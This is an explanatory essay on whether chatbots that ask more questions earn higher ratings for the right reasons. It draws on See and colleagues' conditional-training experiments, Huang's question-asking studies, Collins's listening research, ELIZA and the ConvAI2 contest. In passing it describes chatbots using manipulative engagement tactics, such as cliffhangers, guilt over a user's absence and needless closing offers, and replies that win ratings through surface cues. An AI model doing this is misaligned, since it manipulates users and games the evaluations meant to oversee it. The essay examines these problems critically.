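# Do questions make a chatbot seem attentive, and do ratings that reward them measure good conversation?

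## What is being judged when a chatbot asks questions

People use chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, for tasks such as finding a fact or drafting a letter, or for company and small talk. A conversation has no single correct answer, so developers usually compare versions of a chatbot by asking people to rate their conversations. People often rate chatbots that ask questions as more engaging and more understanding. These higher ratings may reflect a better conversation or little more than the presence of a question.

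Suppose a user writes that their grandfather died last month. One chatbot replies, "Were you close?" Another replies, "Do you have any pets?" Each reply asks one question, but only the first depends on what the user wrote. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same pair to explain what it means for a reply to relate to the message before it. In its version, condolences come before the question about the grandfather, and the question about pets is typical of what the researchers' program produced before they adjusted it.

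### Kinds of question

A follow-up question, such as "Were you close?", asks the other person to say more about something they have just said, while a topic-switching question, such as "Do you have any pets?", introduces an unrelated subject. Psychologists make the same distinction in human conversation. For *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) had three assistants independently sort the questions in each of 368 online chat transcripts. In one follow-up, a person mentions planning a trip to Canada and their partner asks whether they have been there before. In one topic switch, a person says they work at a dry cleaner's and their partner asks what they like doing for fun. The assistants agreed well on both types, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when coders agree perfectly) of .87 for follow-ups and .86 for full changes of topic. Alpha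 was only .47 for questions that partly changed the subject, so counting follow-up questions involves some difficult judgments about those cases.

A chatbot asks a clarifying question, by contrast, to learn what the user wants before, or instead of, giving an answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a test of this skill, includes requests such as "Please tell me about the seal" and "Help me write a report", which leave open which seal and what kind of report the user means. The same question can be a follow-up or a clarification, depending on the conversation. If the grieving user had asked for help with a eulogy, "Were you close?" would be a clarifying question, since the draft depends on the answer. Researchers don't always use these terms consistently. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a paper on ambiguous requests to language models, uses "follow-up question" for a question that clarifies what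 the user meant.

Another kind of question is the closing offer, which comes at the end of a reply and invites the user to continue, as in "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" Such an offer can be useful, but a chatbot may also make it when the user already has everything they came for.

The question rate, the share of a speaker's turns that contain a question, counts all of these alike. It is appealing because a computer can calculate it instantly. See and colleagues identified questions by looking for question marks.

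### What raters report

Perceived attentiveness is how closely a speaker believes the other party was listening. See and colleagues asked people how much their chat partner seemed to pay attention to what they said, with answers running from "Always ignored what I said" to "Always paid attention to what I said". This question measures an impression, which is often wrong even between humans. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 people. Participants' minds wandered 24% of the time, and both speakers and outside observers consistently overestimated how attentive listeners were.

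Perceived responsiveness is broader than attentiveness and refers to the feeling of being understood, valued and cared for by the other party. *Feeling heard* traces the idea to research on intimate relationships, such as those between partners or between parent and child. Huang and colleagues applied it to people who had just met. A listener who could repeat every word back but showed no concern would score well on attentiveness and badly on perceived responsiveness. When the other party is a chatbot, the measure still records how the user feels, but not whether the program cares or is able to care.

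Engagingness is a rating of how much a person enjoyed talking to a chatbot, which is what See and colleagues asked people. Other researchers use "engagement" to describe behavior. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) described how Amazon judged the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built chatbots for its voice assistant. They treated the number of turns and the length of a conversation as signs of engagement. They acknowledged that a conversation can also run long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding and the user keeps rephrasing, but they concluded from a random sample of conversations that this hardly affected the totals.

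None of these is the same as conversational quality, which depends on whether replies are coherent, use what the user said, suit the user's feelings and serve the user's purpose. To judge that, someone has to compare the reply with the rest of the conversation. Amazon partly did this, separately from its star ratings, by having annotators mark incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies in hundreds of thousands of exchanges and calculating an error rate for each chatbot. "Do you have any pets?" would count as an error on that measure, even though a lonely user might enjoy the conversation about dogs that followed.

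### Who rates, and how

Participant raters judge a conversation they took part in, while observer raters read a transcript of other people's conversation. In the main experiment by See and colleagues, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chatted for six turns and then rated their partner, mostly on four-point scales. Alexa Prize users gave one to five stars for how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. Venkatesh and colleagues say that most earlier evaluations of small talk had relied on separate raters who judged the conversations afterwards.

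Small changes in the instructions can change the ratings. Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 users to rate their own conversations specifically for engagement, and their average rating was 2.4, compared with 3 from users in general. Venkatesh and colleagues suspected that people rate more harshly when judging interest in particular. The recruits may also have differed from ordinary users in other ways.

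Instead of using a scale, an evaluator can put two conversations side by side and ask which is better, so raters don't have to decide what a 3 means. See and colleagues found that the choice of method can matter a good deal. They tested versions of their program that used rarer, more specific words, and participants who rated these on a scale did not find them clearly more interesting. When observers chose between two transcripts, three of these versions won between 56% and 84% of the time against the comparison program. The experimenters had switched both from participants to observers and from scales to choices, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

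A language model can also do the rating, following written instructions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a model look for "uncalled-for engagement patterns" in a chatbot's replies. These include cliffhangers, guilt-inducing remarks about the user's absence, and personal-sounding closing lines after a plain factual question, with an exception for users who asked for a chatty companion. A human participant might well rate a reply higher for the same closing line because it seems friendly. Developers also train preference models on human choices between replies to predict which reply people will prefer. If the human raters like questions, the model's predictions can favor them too.

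### When a rating is valid

A rating is valid for a purpose if it rises and falls with what the evaluator wants to measure. Agreement among raters does not guarantee validity, since they may all be responding to the same irrelevant feature.

See and colleagues twice found signs that crowdworkers were not rating what they had been asked to rate. When the scale failed to pick up differences in interest, the researchers suspected that crowdworkers had been rating the task, a get-to-know-you chat between invented characters, rather than the chatbot. Later, after reading 100 examples themselves, the researchers picked a setting that made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener at that setting. Crowdworkers also found its replies less sensible (3.41 out of 4, down from 3.70), and the researchers guessed that crowdworkers forgave a bland, unrelated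 reply more readily than a slightly nonsensical one. If so, the listening score partly measured something other than listening. The researchers' own reading of the 100 examples can also be disputed, but they and the crowdworkers were plainly judging different things.

A surface cue is an easily noticed feature of a reply that raises ratings whether or not the reply is good. The worry is that questions are such a cue, since a question mark at the end of a message is very easy to notice.

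### Three ways a question can raise a rating

A question can earn a higher rating by getting information that improves later replies. If a user asks about seals, for example, the chatbot can ask whether they mean the animal or the wax stamp, and then answer about the right one. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual sequence as spotting the ambiguity, asking for what is missing and then answering, and it identifies answering as the bottleneck. A chatbot that asks a sensible question but makes poor use of the reply has mostly wasted the user's turn. The same applies to small talk, where asking "Were you close?" after a death might reveal years of estrangement, which calls for a different response from simple grief. In both cases, a rater who sees only the question can't observe the benefit, because it comes in later replies.

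A question can also raise the rating by showing that the chatbot used what the user said. "Were you close?" makes sense only if someone has mentioned a person. Huang and colleagues hold that asking a follow-up question requires listening and understanding. Collins (2022) goes further in *When listening is spoken*, claiming that spoken evidence of listening works best partly because people cannot fake it, whereas they can fake attentiveness in other ways. If that were true of chatbots, a rating gain from follow-up questions would be good evidence of a better conversation.

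Raters may instead reward a question simply for being a question, because it gives the user the next turn and looks like interest. If they are responding only to this surface cue, an unrelated question such as "Do you have any pets?" should earn about as much credit as a follow-up such as "Were you close?"

One question can work in all three ways at once, and the score at the end is a single number.

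### ELIZA

An early chatbot showed that a program can ask plausible questions without understanding what it is told. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. In the paper's sample conversation, 11 of the program's 15 replies are questions, all built from templates. Weizenbaum illustrated the method by asking readers to imagine a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only the words "I am". Wishing to appear interested, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The program likewise copies whatever follows "I am" into its question, without using the meaning.

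ELIZA's last line in the sample dialogue is its most penetrating, and reads like a therapist making a connection. The user has been talking about a father who is afraid of everybody, then types "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come here, a remark from the user's third message. The script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper shows that this question was a fallback. The program saved certain earlier remarks containing "my" and brought one back when it found no keyword in the latest message. The dialogue doesn't seem to have been much polished for print. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of running the recovered original code, reports that the program's output matched the published exchange except in two places.

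If the same script is given the grandfather sentence, its rules for "my" can produce the reply "Is it important to you that your grandfather died last month?" This is clearly a follow-up question, and it repeats the user's own words, but it is a dreadful thing to say to someone in mourning.

A person who asks a follow-up question has very probably taken in what you said, but ELIZA could ask one by matching a word and filling in a template. Present-day language models do not work from such templates, so ELIZA does not prove that they ask questions without understanding. Still, a follow-up question from a program is not enough, without further evidence, to show that the program understood.

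Weizenbaum thought that users supplied most of ELIZA's apparent understanding themselves. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. That assumption lets you keep your "sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum collected no ratings, but he reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. This shows that the effect exists, but not how large it is. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study this kind of misreading, though he never ran the experiments. An unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's papers discusses people who believe they are understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

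### The decision

If a developer has two versions of a chatbot and the one that asks more questions gets higher ratings, should the gain count as an improvement?

There is a decent case that ratings rewarding questions do measure good conversation. In an interview that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum later pointed out that people at cocktail parties keep conversations going all the time without fully understanding each other. "It's not cheating," he said. If a chatbot's purpose is to be pleasant company and its users enjoy it more, then it has become better at its purpose, and it hardly matters which feature of the replies caused the improvement.

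That case supports a claim about enjoyment, but not the claims that often accompany a higher score, that the chatbot listens better or that its replies will be more useful. Weizenbaum had a stricter test for understanding in 1966, which was whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, rather than merely continue the conversation. Asking a question is about the easiest way to continue a conversation. A developer who wants to claim more than enjoyment therefore has to find out what effect the extra questions had. In the grandfather example, that means reading what the chatbot writes after the user answers, "Yes, very."

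## What questions convey when people talk to each other

People bring the habits of human conversation to chatbots, and in human conversation a question usually means that the person asking wants to know the answer. Much of the evidence on how questions affect people's impressions of each other comes from Huang and colleagues. They ran two experiments in which strangers chatted by text, had outsiders read the transcripts from one experiment, and analyzed recordings of speed dates.

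### Asking more questions

In the first experiment, the researchers put pairs of strangers in separate laboratory cubicles and had them get to know each other by instant message for 15 minutes. They told one person in each pair, without the other's knowledge, to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. These limits marked the top and bottom quarters in an earlier pilot, where people asked between six and seven questions on average. The final sample was 199 pairs.

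People with the high quota asked a question in 39% of their turns, compared with 22% for people with the low quota and 28% for those with no instruction. Everyone then rated their partner from 1 to 7 on four statements, including "I would enjoy spending time with my partner." People with the high quota received an average rating of 5.79, and people with the low quota received 5.31. The gap was about a third of the usual spread in ratings (Cohen's d = 0.35). If you drew one rating at random from each of these two groups, the high-quota rating would be higher roughly 60% of the time.

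Instructing people to ask more questions made them more likable but did not demonstrably make them better informed about their partners. The researchers had participants guess how much their partner enjoyed nine activities, such as cooking and watching sports, and compared the guesses with the partner's own answers. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, people with the high quota scored .33 and people with the low quota .27, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .21). Among people with no instruction, those who asked more did guess better (r = .25). Huang and colleagues suggest that the effort of having to ask a set number of questions may have kept people from retaining the answers. The test was also narrow, because people can learn more about a stranger in a quarter of an hour than how much they enjoy nine leisure activities.

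The askers did not realize that their questions made their partners like them more. When asked how much their partner liked them, people with the high quota guessed 5.27 and people with the low quota guessed 5.19, which is no real difference. Surveying users on whether they would like a chatbot to ask more questions may therefore poorly predict how they will rate one that does.

A weakness of this design is that the partner without instructions could adapt, for instance by asking fewer questions in return. In the second experiment, run online with 169 pairs, Huang and colleagues separately assigned a question quota to each person in a pair. Frequent askers again received higher ratings, 6.02 against 5.79 (d = 0.27). The number of questions the rater had asked made no detectable difference, so people were not simply rewarding partners who behaved as they did.

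Both effects are modest, but random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the instruction caused them. It is harder to say how. A person who has to ask nine questions also has less time to talk about themselves, and talking about oneself has social drawbacks of its own.

### Did the askers seem more responsive?

Huang and colleagues attribute the gain in liking to perceived responsiveness, meaning that people like someone whose questions make them feel understood. Research assistants, not the people in the chats, rated responsiveness by reading the transcripts and judging how responsive each person would have seemed to their partner. In the laboratory experiment, they gave frequent askers 4.68 and infrequent askers 4.37 on a 7-point scale. In the online experiment, the gap was much smaller, 4.69 against 4.62, but still statistically significant.

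The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated that responsiveness accounted for part of the gain in liking in both experiments, but the uncertainty was wide. The standardized estimate was 0.12 in the laboratory (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.25) and 0.07 online (0.00 to 0.14).

There are two reasons for caution besides the width of those intervals. The researchers randomized the number of questions but not how responsive people were, so a third factor, such as a conversation that happened to go well, could have raised both responsiveness and liking. Also, the assistants who rated responsiveness could see the questions. If they took a question mark as a sign of responsiveness, their ratings partly measured how many questions people had been told to ask, and the analysis would find a link whether or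 not the partner had felt understood.

The participants also rated some statements that are closer to what chatbot evaluators want to know. These included "I thought this conversation was engaging" after the laboratory chats and "This person understands my situation" after the online chats. Huang and colleagues list these items in an appendix but do not report the results. They put their data online, so another researcher may be able to calculate them. The published results support a claim about liking directly, but their only evidence about feeling understood comes from outsiders' guesses.

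### People who only read the conversation

Huang and colleagues next recruited 644 online observers who did not know about the quotas and had each read one transcript from the online experiment. They analyzed answers from the 612 who remained after exclusions. The observers liked frequent askers no more than infrequent ones; the estimate was slightly negative (−0.04, with a standard error of 0.04). They slightly preferred people whose partner had the high quota (0.08, p = .04) and who therefore spent the chat answering.

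Huang and colleagues tested directly whether the quota affected participants' liking more than observers', and found that it did (p = .001). This test was needed because a gain could be significant among participants but not among observers by chance, even if the quota affected both groups equally.

Their explanation is that people like someone who is responsive to them personally. An observer takes no part in the conversation, so none of the questions can follow up on anything they said. Observers may prefer the person who answers for a simpler reason, which is that answers reveal much more about a person than questions do. Someone reading the transcript learns about one person's job and trip to Canada, but very little about the person who keeps asking questions.

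The research assistants were outsiders too, and they did rate frequent askers as more responsive. It seems that a reader can notice one stranger paying attention to another without liking the attentive one. An observer's judgment of a chatbot's questions could therefore depend on whether the evaluator asks how well the chatbot listened or which chatbot the observer would rather talk to. Huang and colleagues also asked the observers to guess how much the participants liked each other. The observers guessed poorly and did not expect frequent askers to be any more popular with their partners.

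### Which questions helped

People had quotas for how many questions to ask, but they chose which kinds to ask. To see which kinds went with better impressions, Huang and colleagues combined the 368 chats from both experiments. They used regression, which estimates the association between each kind of question and a rating while holding the other kinds constant. Besides follow-up and topic-switching questions, they looked at mirror questions, which return the partner's own question ("I had eggs and fruit. How about you?"), and introductory ones ("Hey, how's it going?").

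| Type of question | Share of all questions | Association with responsiveness, as coders rated it | Association with liking, as partners rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 40.5% | 1.92 (0.35) | 0.89 (0.36) |
| Topic-switching | 27.6% | −2.83 (0.41) | −0.29 (0.43) |
| Mirror | 19.0% | 0.16 (0.47) | −0.03 (0.49) |
| Introductory | 5.5% | 0.98 (1.11) | −0.80 (1.17) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could well be chance. The shares add up to less than 100% because Huang and colleagues left out rhetorical questions and partial changes of topic, which were rare. Coders rated people as more responsive if they asked more follow-up questions and less responsive if they switched topics more often. Partners liked people who asked more follow-ups. The estimate for topic switches is too uncertain to show whether they helped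 or hurt liking.

Questions that changed the topic went with lower responsiveness ratings, which is evidence against the idea that people reward any question simply for being a question. But this comparison isn't an experiment, and a dull conversation may have led to the change of topic rather than resulted from it. A person whose partner gives one-word answers has little to follow up on and will probably change the subject.

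The quotas provide some indirect evidence that follow-ups increase liking. Follow-ups made up 41.5% of the questions from people with the high quota and 28% of those from people with the low one, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the gain in liking. Huang and colleagues suspect that early questions draw out information that makes later follow-ups easy. But nobody in these experiments was told to ask follow-ups instead of topic-switching questions, and that comparison is needed to settle whether follow-ups themselves increase liking.

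The impression a question makes also depends on what the asker does with the answer. Yeomans and Wood Brooks, in *Boomerasking* (2025), studied people who ask a question, let the other person reply, and then answer it themselves. For example, they ask "How was your weekend?" and, after the reply, say "Mine was amazing!" People who do this think they make a good impression, but their partners find them insincere and prefer someone who just talks about their own weekend without asking first. So a question can leave a worse impression than no question if the asker then shows little interest in the answer, and a rating given right after the question would miss that.

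### The dispute over speed dating

For their last study, Huang and colleagues used other researchers' recordings of 110 people at speed-dating events. Each person went on 15 to 19 four-minute dates and said after each one whether they wanted to see that partner again. There were far too many questions to sort by hand, so Huang's team trained a program on the questions that their assistants had already labeled. In tests against human labels, it was about 87% accurate at detecting follow-up questions.

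People who asked follow-up questions in a larger share of their turns got more offers of a second date. An 8-percentage-point difference in that share was associated with about one extra offer in an evening of 20 dates. The estimate was 0.31 (standard error 0.13) after an adjustment for how picky each partner was. It shrank to 0.11 (standard error 0.20) when the researchers also adjusted for the asker, which amounts to comparing each person's dates with that same person's other dates. People who generally asked more follow-ups did better, but there was no clear sign that any given person did better on the dates when they asked more. Charm or good looks could produce this pattern if charming or good-looking people also ask more questions. Huang and colleagues said that this study could not show cause, and they described asking as a fairly stable trait.

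Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalyzed the same dates and disagreed. They used a social relations model, a statistical method for interactions with many partners, to separate how much a person asks everyone, how much everyone asks that person, and what is specific to a pair. About a third of the variation in asking came from the asker, another third from the particular pair, and a smaller part from the partner's tendency to attract questions. Follow-ups and topic switches were so closely correlated that they were largely the same measure. At least among men, asking more questions tended to go with fewer offers of a second date. Kluger and Malloy concluded that an offer of a second date is not the same as liking, and that asking questions is different from listening.

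Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues (2019) replied in *It helps to ask* that the critics had tested the wrong variables, made analytical choices that did not suit the data, and misrepresented the original findings. They maintained that the results were reliable.

An evaluator doesn't have to decide who was right about the speed dates, because the reanalysis doesn't affect the two randomized experiments, the observer ratings or the comparison of question types in the typed chats, where human coders rather than a program sorted the questions. It does weaken the claim that follow-ups in particular helped on the dates, but that claim was already the least secure in the article, given how far the estimate fell once Huang and colleagues adjusted for the asker.

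The critics' point that asking differs from listening applies beyond their reanalysis and is hard to deny. Someone can listen closely for ten minutes without asking anything, and a boomerasker may ask a good question but barely register the reply. Huang and colleagues called asking "a critical component of active listening", which is compatible with this distinction. Their experiments measured how much partners liked the askers, and the one test of what the askers had taken in, the quiz about activities, showed no significant gain. The experiments therefore don't show that frequent askers listened better.

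### Whether the data are sound

The article has also faced doubt because of one of its five authors, Francesca Gino. In June 2023 Harvard University placed her on administrative leave and requested the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, because of concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors, including Julia Minson, who also worked on the question-asking article, then created Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from.

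In the Many Co-Authors entry for the article by Huang and colleagues, all four of Gino's co-authors say she was not involved in collecting data for any of the studies. The entry has no answers about access to the raw data because the site asked about that only when co-authors said that Gino had been involved or that they did not know. The site posts answers as it receives them, without vetting them, and the co-authors have an interest in the paper not being retracted.

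Yeomans wrote on the site in November 2023 that an independent audit was under way, and the journal later published the outcome as *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025). The auditors found several minor errors in how the article reported some results, but no reason to doubt the integrity of the data collection. The substantive result of every hypothesis test stayed the same. Some decimals in the 2017 article may be slightly off, and the corrected figures are online.

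### Feeling heard and being heard

Huang and colleagues did not record whether the askers in their experiments were paying attention. To know whether a speaker is right to feel heard, researchers need information about the listener from a second source. Collins and colleagues got it by asking listeners in private, instructing them not to listen, and making it physically hard for them to hear. Their five studies found that people's minds wandered 24% of the time. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap*, an article from the business school where Collins teaches, describes the designs and numbers.

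In one study, 200 people talked in pairs over Zoom for 25 minutes. Every five minutes, each person privately reported either whether they were listening or whether they thought their partner was. Speakers were right about their partners 70% of the time. If minds wandered 24% of the time in these conversations, a speaker who always assumed their partner was listening would have been right 76% of the time. When listeners reported that their minds were wandering, nearly 80% of speakers reported at the same moment that they felt heard. Together these figures imply that speakers felt heard about 86% of the time when their partner was listening, so feeling heard was only a weak sign of the partner's attention.

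People can also fake listening when asked. The researchers had 302 participants talk in pairs, in person, for five minutes while commercials played on a screen that only one person in each pair could see. They told some of the people facing the screen to listen, some to watch the commercials, and some to watch while pretending to listen. Those told only to watch predicted that their partners would rate them 4.78 on a 6-point scale, but their partners gave them 5.18. The other two groups received 5.36 and 5.42, and the speakers could not reliably tell the three groups apart.

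Observers also had trouble telling who was listening, even though they, unlike the speakers, didn't have to think about what to say next. Another 300 people watched one-minute clips of the listeners after receiving tips on cues such as nods and smiles. They identified a listener's instructions correctly 37% of the time, when guessing among three possibilities would give 33%. They judged 75% of the listeners who had been concentrating on the commercials to be attentive, compared with 76% of listeners overall. In a smaller study, 90 people watched silent clips of their own faces and were wrong 36% of the time about whether they had been listening to a story or concentrating on the lyrics of a song.

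In the experiment closest to the problem with chatbots, more than 300 people had ten-minute Zoom conversations in which the researchers garbled none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the speaker's words before they reached the listener. The researchers told all the listeners to come across as excellent listeners, and the speakers did not know about the garbling. Speakers whose partners heard everything rated their partners' engagement at 6.22 out of 7, and speakers whose partners could make out only a quarter of the words rated it at 6.00. Speakers' ratings of statements such as "My partner made me feel heard" and "I felt that my partner cared about me" fell noticeably only when three quarters of the words were garbled.

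*From Conversation to Connection*, a doctoral dissertation by Collins (2024), divides listening into attention, processing and expression. A listener takes in the words, works out what they mean, and does something that lets the speaker know. Being heard depends on the first two steps, while feeling heard depends on how the speaker interprets the third. Good listening, on this view, requires both. A follow-up question is a form of expression. Between people, it is better evidence of attention and processing than a nod is, because a person who missed the sentence will usually struggle to ask a question that fits it. Collins therefore recommends follow-up questions, paraphrases and references to earlier remarks to listeners who want to show that they have understood.

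The studies of feigned listening do not test that advice directly. The observers were looking for nods and smiles, and the clips of people's own faces had no sound, so poor detection there is weak evidence of how well people would judge a written question. The garbling experiment is harder to dismiss because its listeners were taking part in a conversation and presumably spoke. Speakers still rated them almost as engaged when they had missed most of what the speaker said.

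### What carries over to chatbots

When people talked to each other, extra questions raised ratings from the person who received them but not from people who read the transcript. An evaluator can reasonably expect chatbot ratings to also depend on whether the rater took part in the conversation. If users prefer the version of a chatbot that asks more questions and observers don't, the observers may just lack the experience that produced the preference. The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the users were fooled. But the users' preference doesn't show that the chatbot took in more of what they said either, since Collins and colleagues found that speakers felt about as well heard when half of their words were garbled for the listener.

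It also makes sense to count follow-up questions separately from questions that change the topic. If a new version of a chatbot asks more of both, one kind could help it while the other hurts it, and a single question rate wouldn't show this.

The size of the human effect does not reliably predict how much a chatbot will gain from asking questions. In the experiments, people with the high quota asked questions in 39% to 46% of their turns. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question does so in 100% of its turns, far above any rate tested. Huang and colleagues expect the benefit to reverse at some point, because a person who only asks questions reveals nothing about themselves and becomes tiresome, but they leave open what would happen at 50 questions. Their participants were also strangers whose only task was to get acquainted, whereas someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed has other reasons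 to like or dislike a question.

Of the inferences people draw from questions, the one from a good question to an attentive listener applies least well to chatbots, as ELIZA showed. A present-day model can easily write a fitting question or restate what the user said. Chatbots also have no close counterpart to the lapses of attention that Collins and colleagues measured in people. A language model doesn't get distracted halfway through a message, but it can process every word and still misread what the user meant.

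Their method is more useful here than their percentages. An evaluator could copy the garbling experiment by secretly deleting part of each user message before the chatbot receives it. If ratings of attentiveness barely fall, they are a poor measure of what the chatbot took in. The evaluator could also adapt the quiz about activities by having users privately answer questions about their preferences before chatting, then having each version of the chatbot predict those answers from the conversation. If the version that asks more questions predicts no better, its extra questions have not helped it learn what the quiz covers, even if users enjoyed answering them.

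## Measuring how the share of questions changes a chatbot's ratings

Huang and colleagues used quotas to influence how often people asked questions. A developer can set a chatbot's question rate much more directly and compare people's ratings of versions that ask at different rates. Researchers at Stanford University and Facebook did this in 2019, shortly after one of the leading chatbots in a contest seemed to have lost because it asked too many questions.

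### The contest

ConvAI2 was a 2018 contest for chatbots that make small talk. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe how crowdworkers judged the finalists. The crowdworker and the chatbot each received a persona, a few invented facts such as "I like to ski", and had four to six turns to get to know each other. The crowdworker then rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation, from 1 to 4. Over 100 conversations per chatbot, the one from the team Lost in Conversation had the highest average, 3.11, and Hugging Face's came second with 2.68. Human partners averaged 3.48.

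The result puzzled the organizers, because Hugging Face's chatbot had come first on all three automatic measures, which score a chatbot against replies that people wrote. Two annotators reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, and they also preferred the winner. They often complained that the runner-up, Hugging Face's chatbot, "asked too many questions". In its 100 conversations, it had begun a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, while people had done so 12 times.

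Dinan and colleagues concluded only tentatively that questions had lowered one chatbot's score, since the two chatbots differed in many other ways. Some contest entries also asked questions that no listener would need to ask. After one user had said "i work on computers", a chatbot asked what they did for a living, and the user answered, "I just told you silly". Counting questions doesn't distinguish asking too often from asking badly. To measure the effect of frequency alone, researchers have to change how often a chatbot asks questions and keep the rest of the chatbot the same.

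### Setting the question rate

See and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the contest report, did this with a method called conditional training. They started with a small neural network that had learned to write replies from 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages, and then from get-to-know-you chats like those in the contest. They trained it further with an extra input, a whole number from 0 to 10, which set the share of replies that should contain a question. For example, 3 meant 30%.

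The researchers checked every human-written reply in the training data for a question mark and sorted the replies at random into 11 equally large groups with different proportions of questions. Group 0 had no questions, group 3 had 30%, and group 10 had only questions. During training, the network received each example's group number and learned to ask questions at the matching rate. When a crowdworker later chatted with it, the researchers fixed one number for the whole conversation and let the network choose when to ask, which it generally did well.

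They had also tried a cruder method, making question words more or less likely as the chatbot wrote each word. Raising the likelihood could produce replies such as "Who? When? How?", and lowering it could suppress harmless sentences such as "I'm learning how to knit". A question mark was a more exact sign of a question. But a follow-up question such as "Were you close?" and a change of topic such as "Do you have any pets?" both end in one, so the experiment varied how often the chatbot asked questions, not which of these kinds it asked.

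The rate of questions also didn't always match the setting. The chatbot tended to repeat itself, so the researchers discouraged it from reusing pairs of words from its earlier messages. Those pairs included "do you" and "what is", which many questions use, and at setting 10 the chatbot asked a question in only 79.7% of its replies. The researchers added a boosted version of setting 10 with a looser rule, which reached 99.5%. Anyone repeating this kind of test should measure the chatbot's actual rate.

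The researchers tested 28 configurations of the chatbot. Six varied the question rate, and most of the others varied repetition, the use of rare words, or how closely replies related to the user's last message. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each configuration for six turns, then rated it on engagingness, interestingness, listening, inquisitiveness, repetition, fluency, making sense, and humanness, meaning how likely they thought it was that their partner was a person. The table gives average ratings out of 4 for the six question settings and for human partners.

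| Question rate | Engagingness | Listening | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 | 2.49 |
| 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 | 2.47 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 | 2.42 |
| 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 | 2.42 |
| 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.43 |
| 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 | 2.26 |
| Human partner | 3.31 | 3.64 | 3.40 |

### Two different peaks

Ratings for engagingness were highest when the chatbot asked questions in 65.7% of its replies, and ratings for listening were highest at 48.9%. People asked questions in only 28.8% of their messages in the human-written chats, yet human partners scored higher than every version of the chatbot on both ratings.

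If the two peaks are real, users enjoyed the conversation more but felt less listened to when the question rate rose from 48.9% to 65.7%. Perhaps the extra questions kept a conversation with a stranger moving but replaced comments on what the user had just said. With separate peaks, no single question rate would be best for both ratings, and a developer who tuned the chatbot for enjoyment would go past the rate at which it seemed most attentive. A gain in engagingness therefore wouldn't be evidence of a gain in perceived attentiveness.

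The peaks are small, however. Individual engagingness ratings typically differed from the average by about 0.9 points. With roughly 100 raters per setting, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.13. The version that asked questions in 65.7% of its replies scored 0.15 points higher than the one that almost never asked, and 0.23 points higher than the one that almost always did. Both differences are less than twice the standard error and could well be due to chance. See and colleagues also adjusted the scores for strict and lenient raters, but the peaks stayed at the same settings and became no more distinct.

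The experiment happens to include something close to a repeat measurement. A version with the same limits on repetition but no question control asked questions in 50.0% of its replies, almost the same rate as the version that scored highest on listening, which asked in 48.9%. The first scored 3.25 on listening and the second 3.37. That 0.12-point difference is nearly as large as the 0.14-point difference between the versions that asked in 48.9% and 65.7% of their replies.

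There is somewhat better evidence that listening scores fall when a chatbot asks questions very often. The drop from 3.37 at a question rate of 48.9% to 3.12 at 79.7% is about 2.4 standard errors. But it is the widest gap among the 15 possible pairs of settings, and the widest of 15 gaps will often look large by chance.

Engagingness scores differed much more between two versions that asked questions almost equally often. Before the researchers dealt with repetition, their standard version asked questions in 80.9% of its replies, often generic ones such as "What music do you like?", and scored 2.35. The later version that asked questions in 79.7% of its replies scored 2.90. This difference of 0.55 points is over twice the range across all six question settings.

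### Did anyone mind the questions?

Only 11.9% of crowdworkers chose "Asked about me too much", the highest answer to "How much did the user try to get to know you?", for the version with a 99.5% question rate. But this version had the lowest engagingness score of the six. Perhaps people enjoyed it less without blaming the questions. If so, a developer can't rely on complaints to find out that a chatbot asks too often.

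Repetition may also explain the low score. This version had a looser rule on repeated wording, so 7.6% of its word pairs had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 0.8% for the version that asked questions in 65.7% of its replies. Crowdworkers also rated this version as more repetitive, and they may have disliked the repeated phrases more than the questions.

See and colleagues caution that the task told people to get to know each other, and that people may be less patient with constant questions in real social conversations. The chats were also short. Over six turns, a rate of 65.7% is about four questions and a rate of 99.5% is about six. People would hardly tire of so few questions, but a companion chatbot may have hundreds of turns with the same user.

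### Enjoyable without seeming human

After adjustment for strict and lenient raters, the most engaging version scored 2.99 for engagingness, close to the human partners' 3.04. It scored 2.35 for humanness, one point below the human partners' 3.35. See and colleagues concluded that a chatbot doesn't have to be humanlike to be enjoyable.

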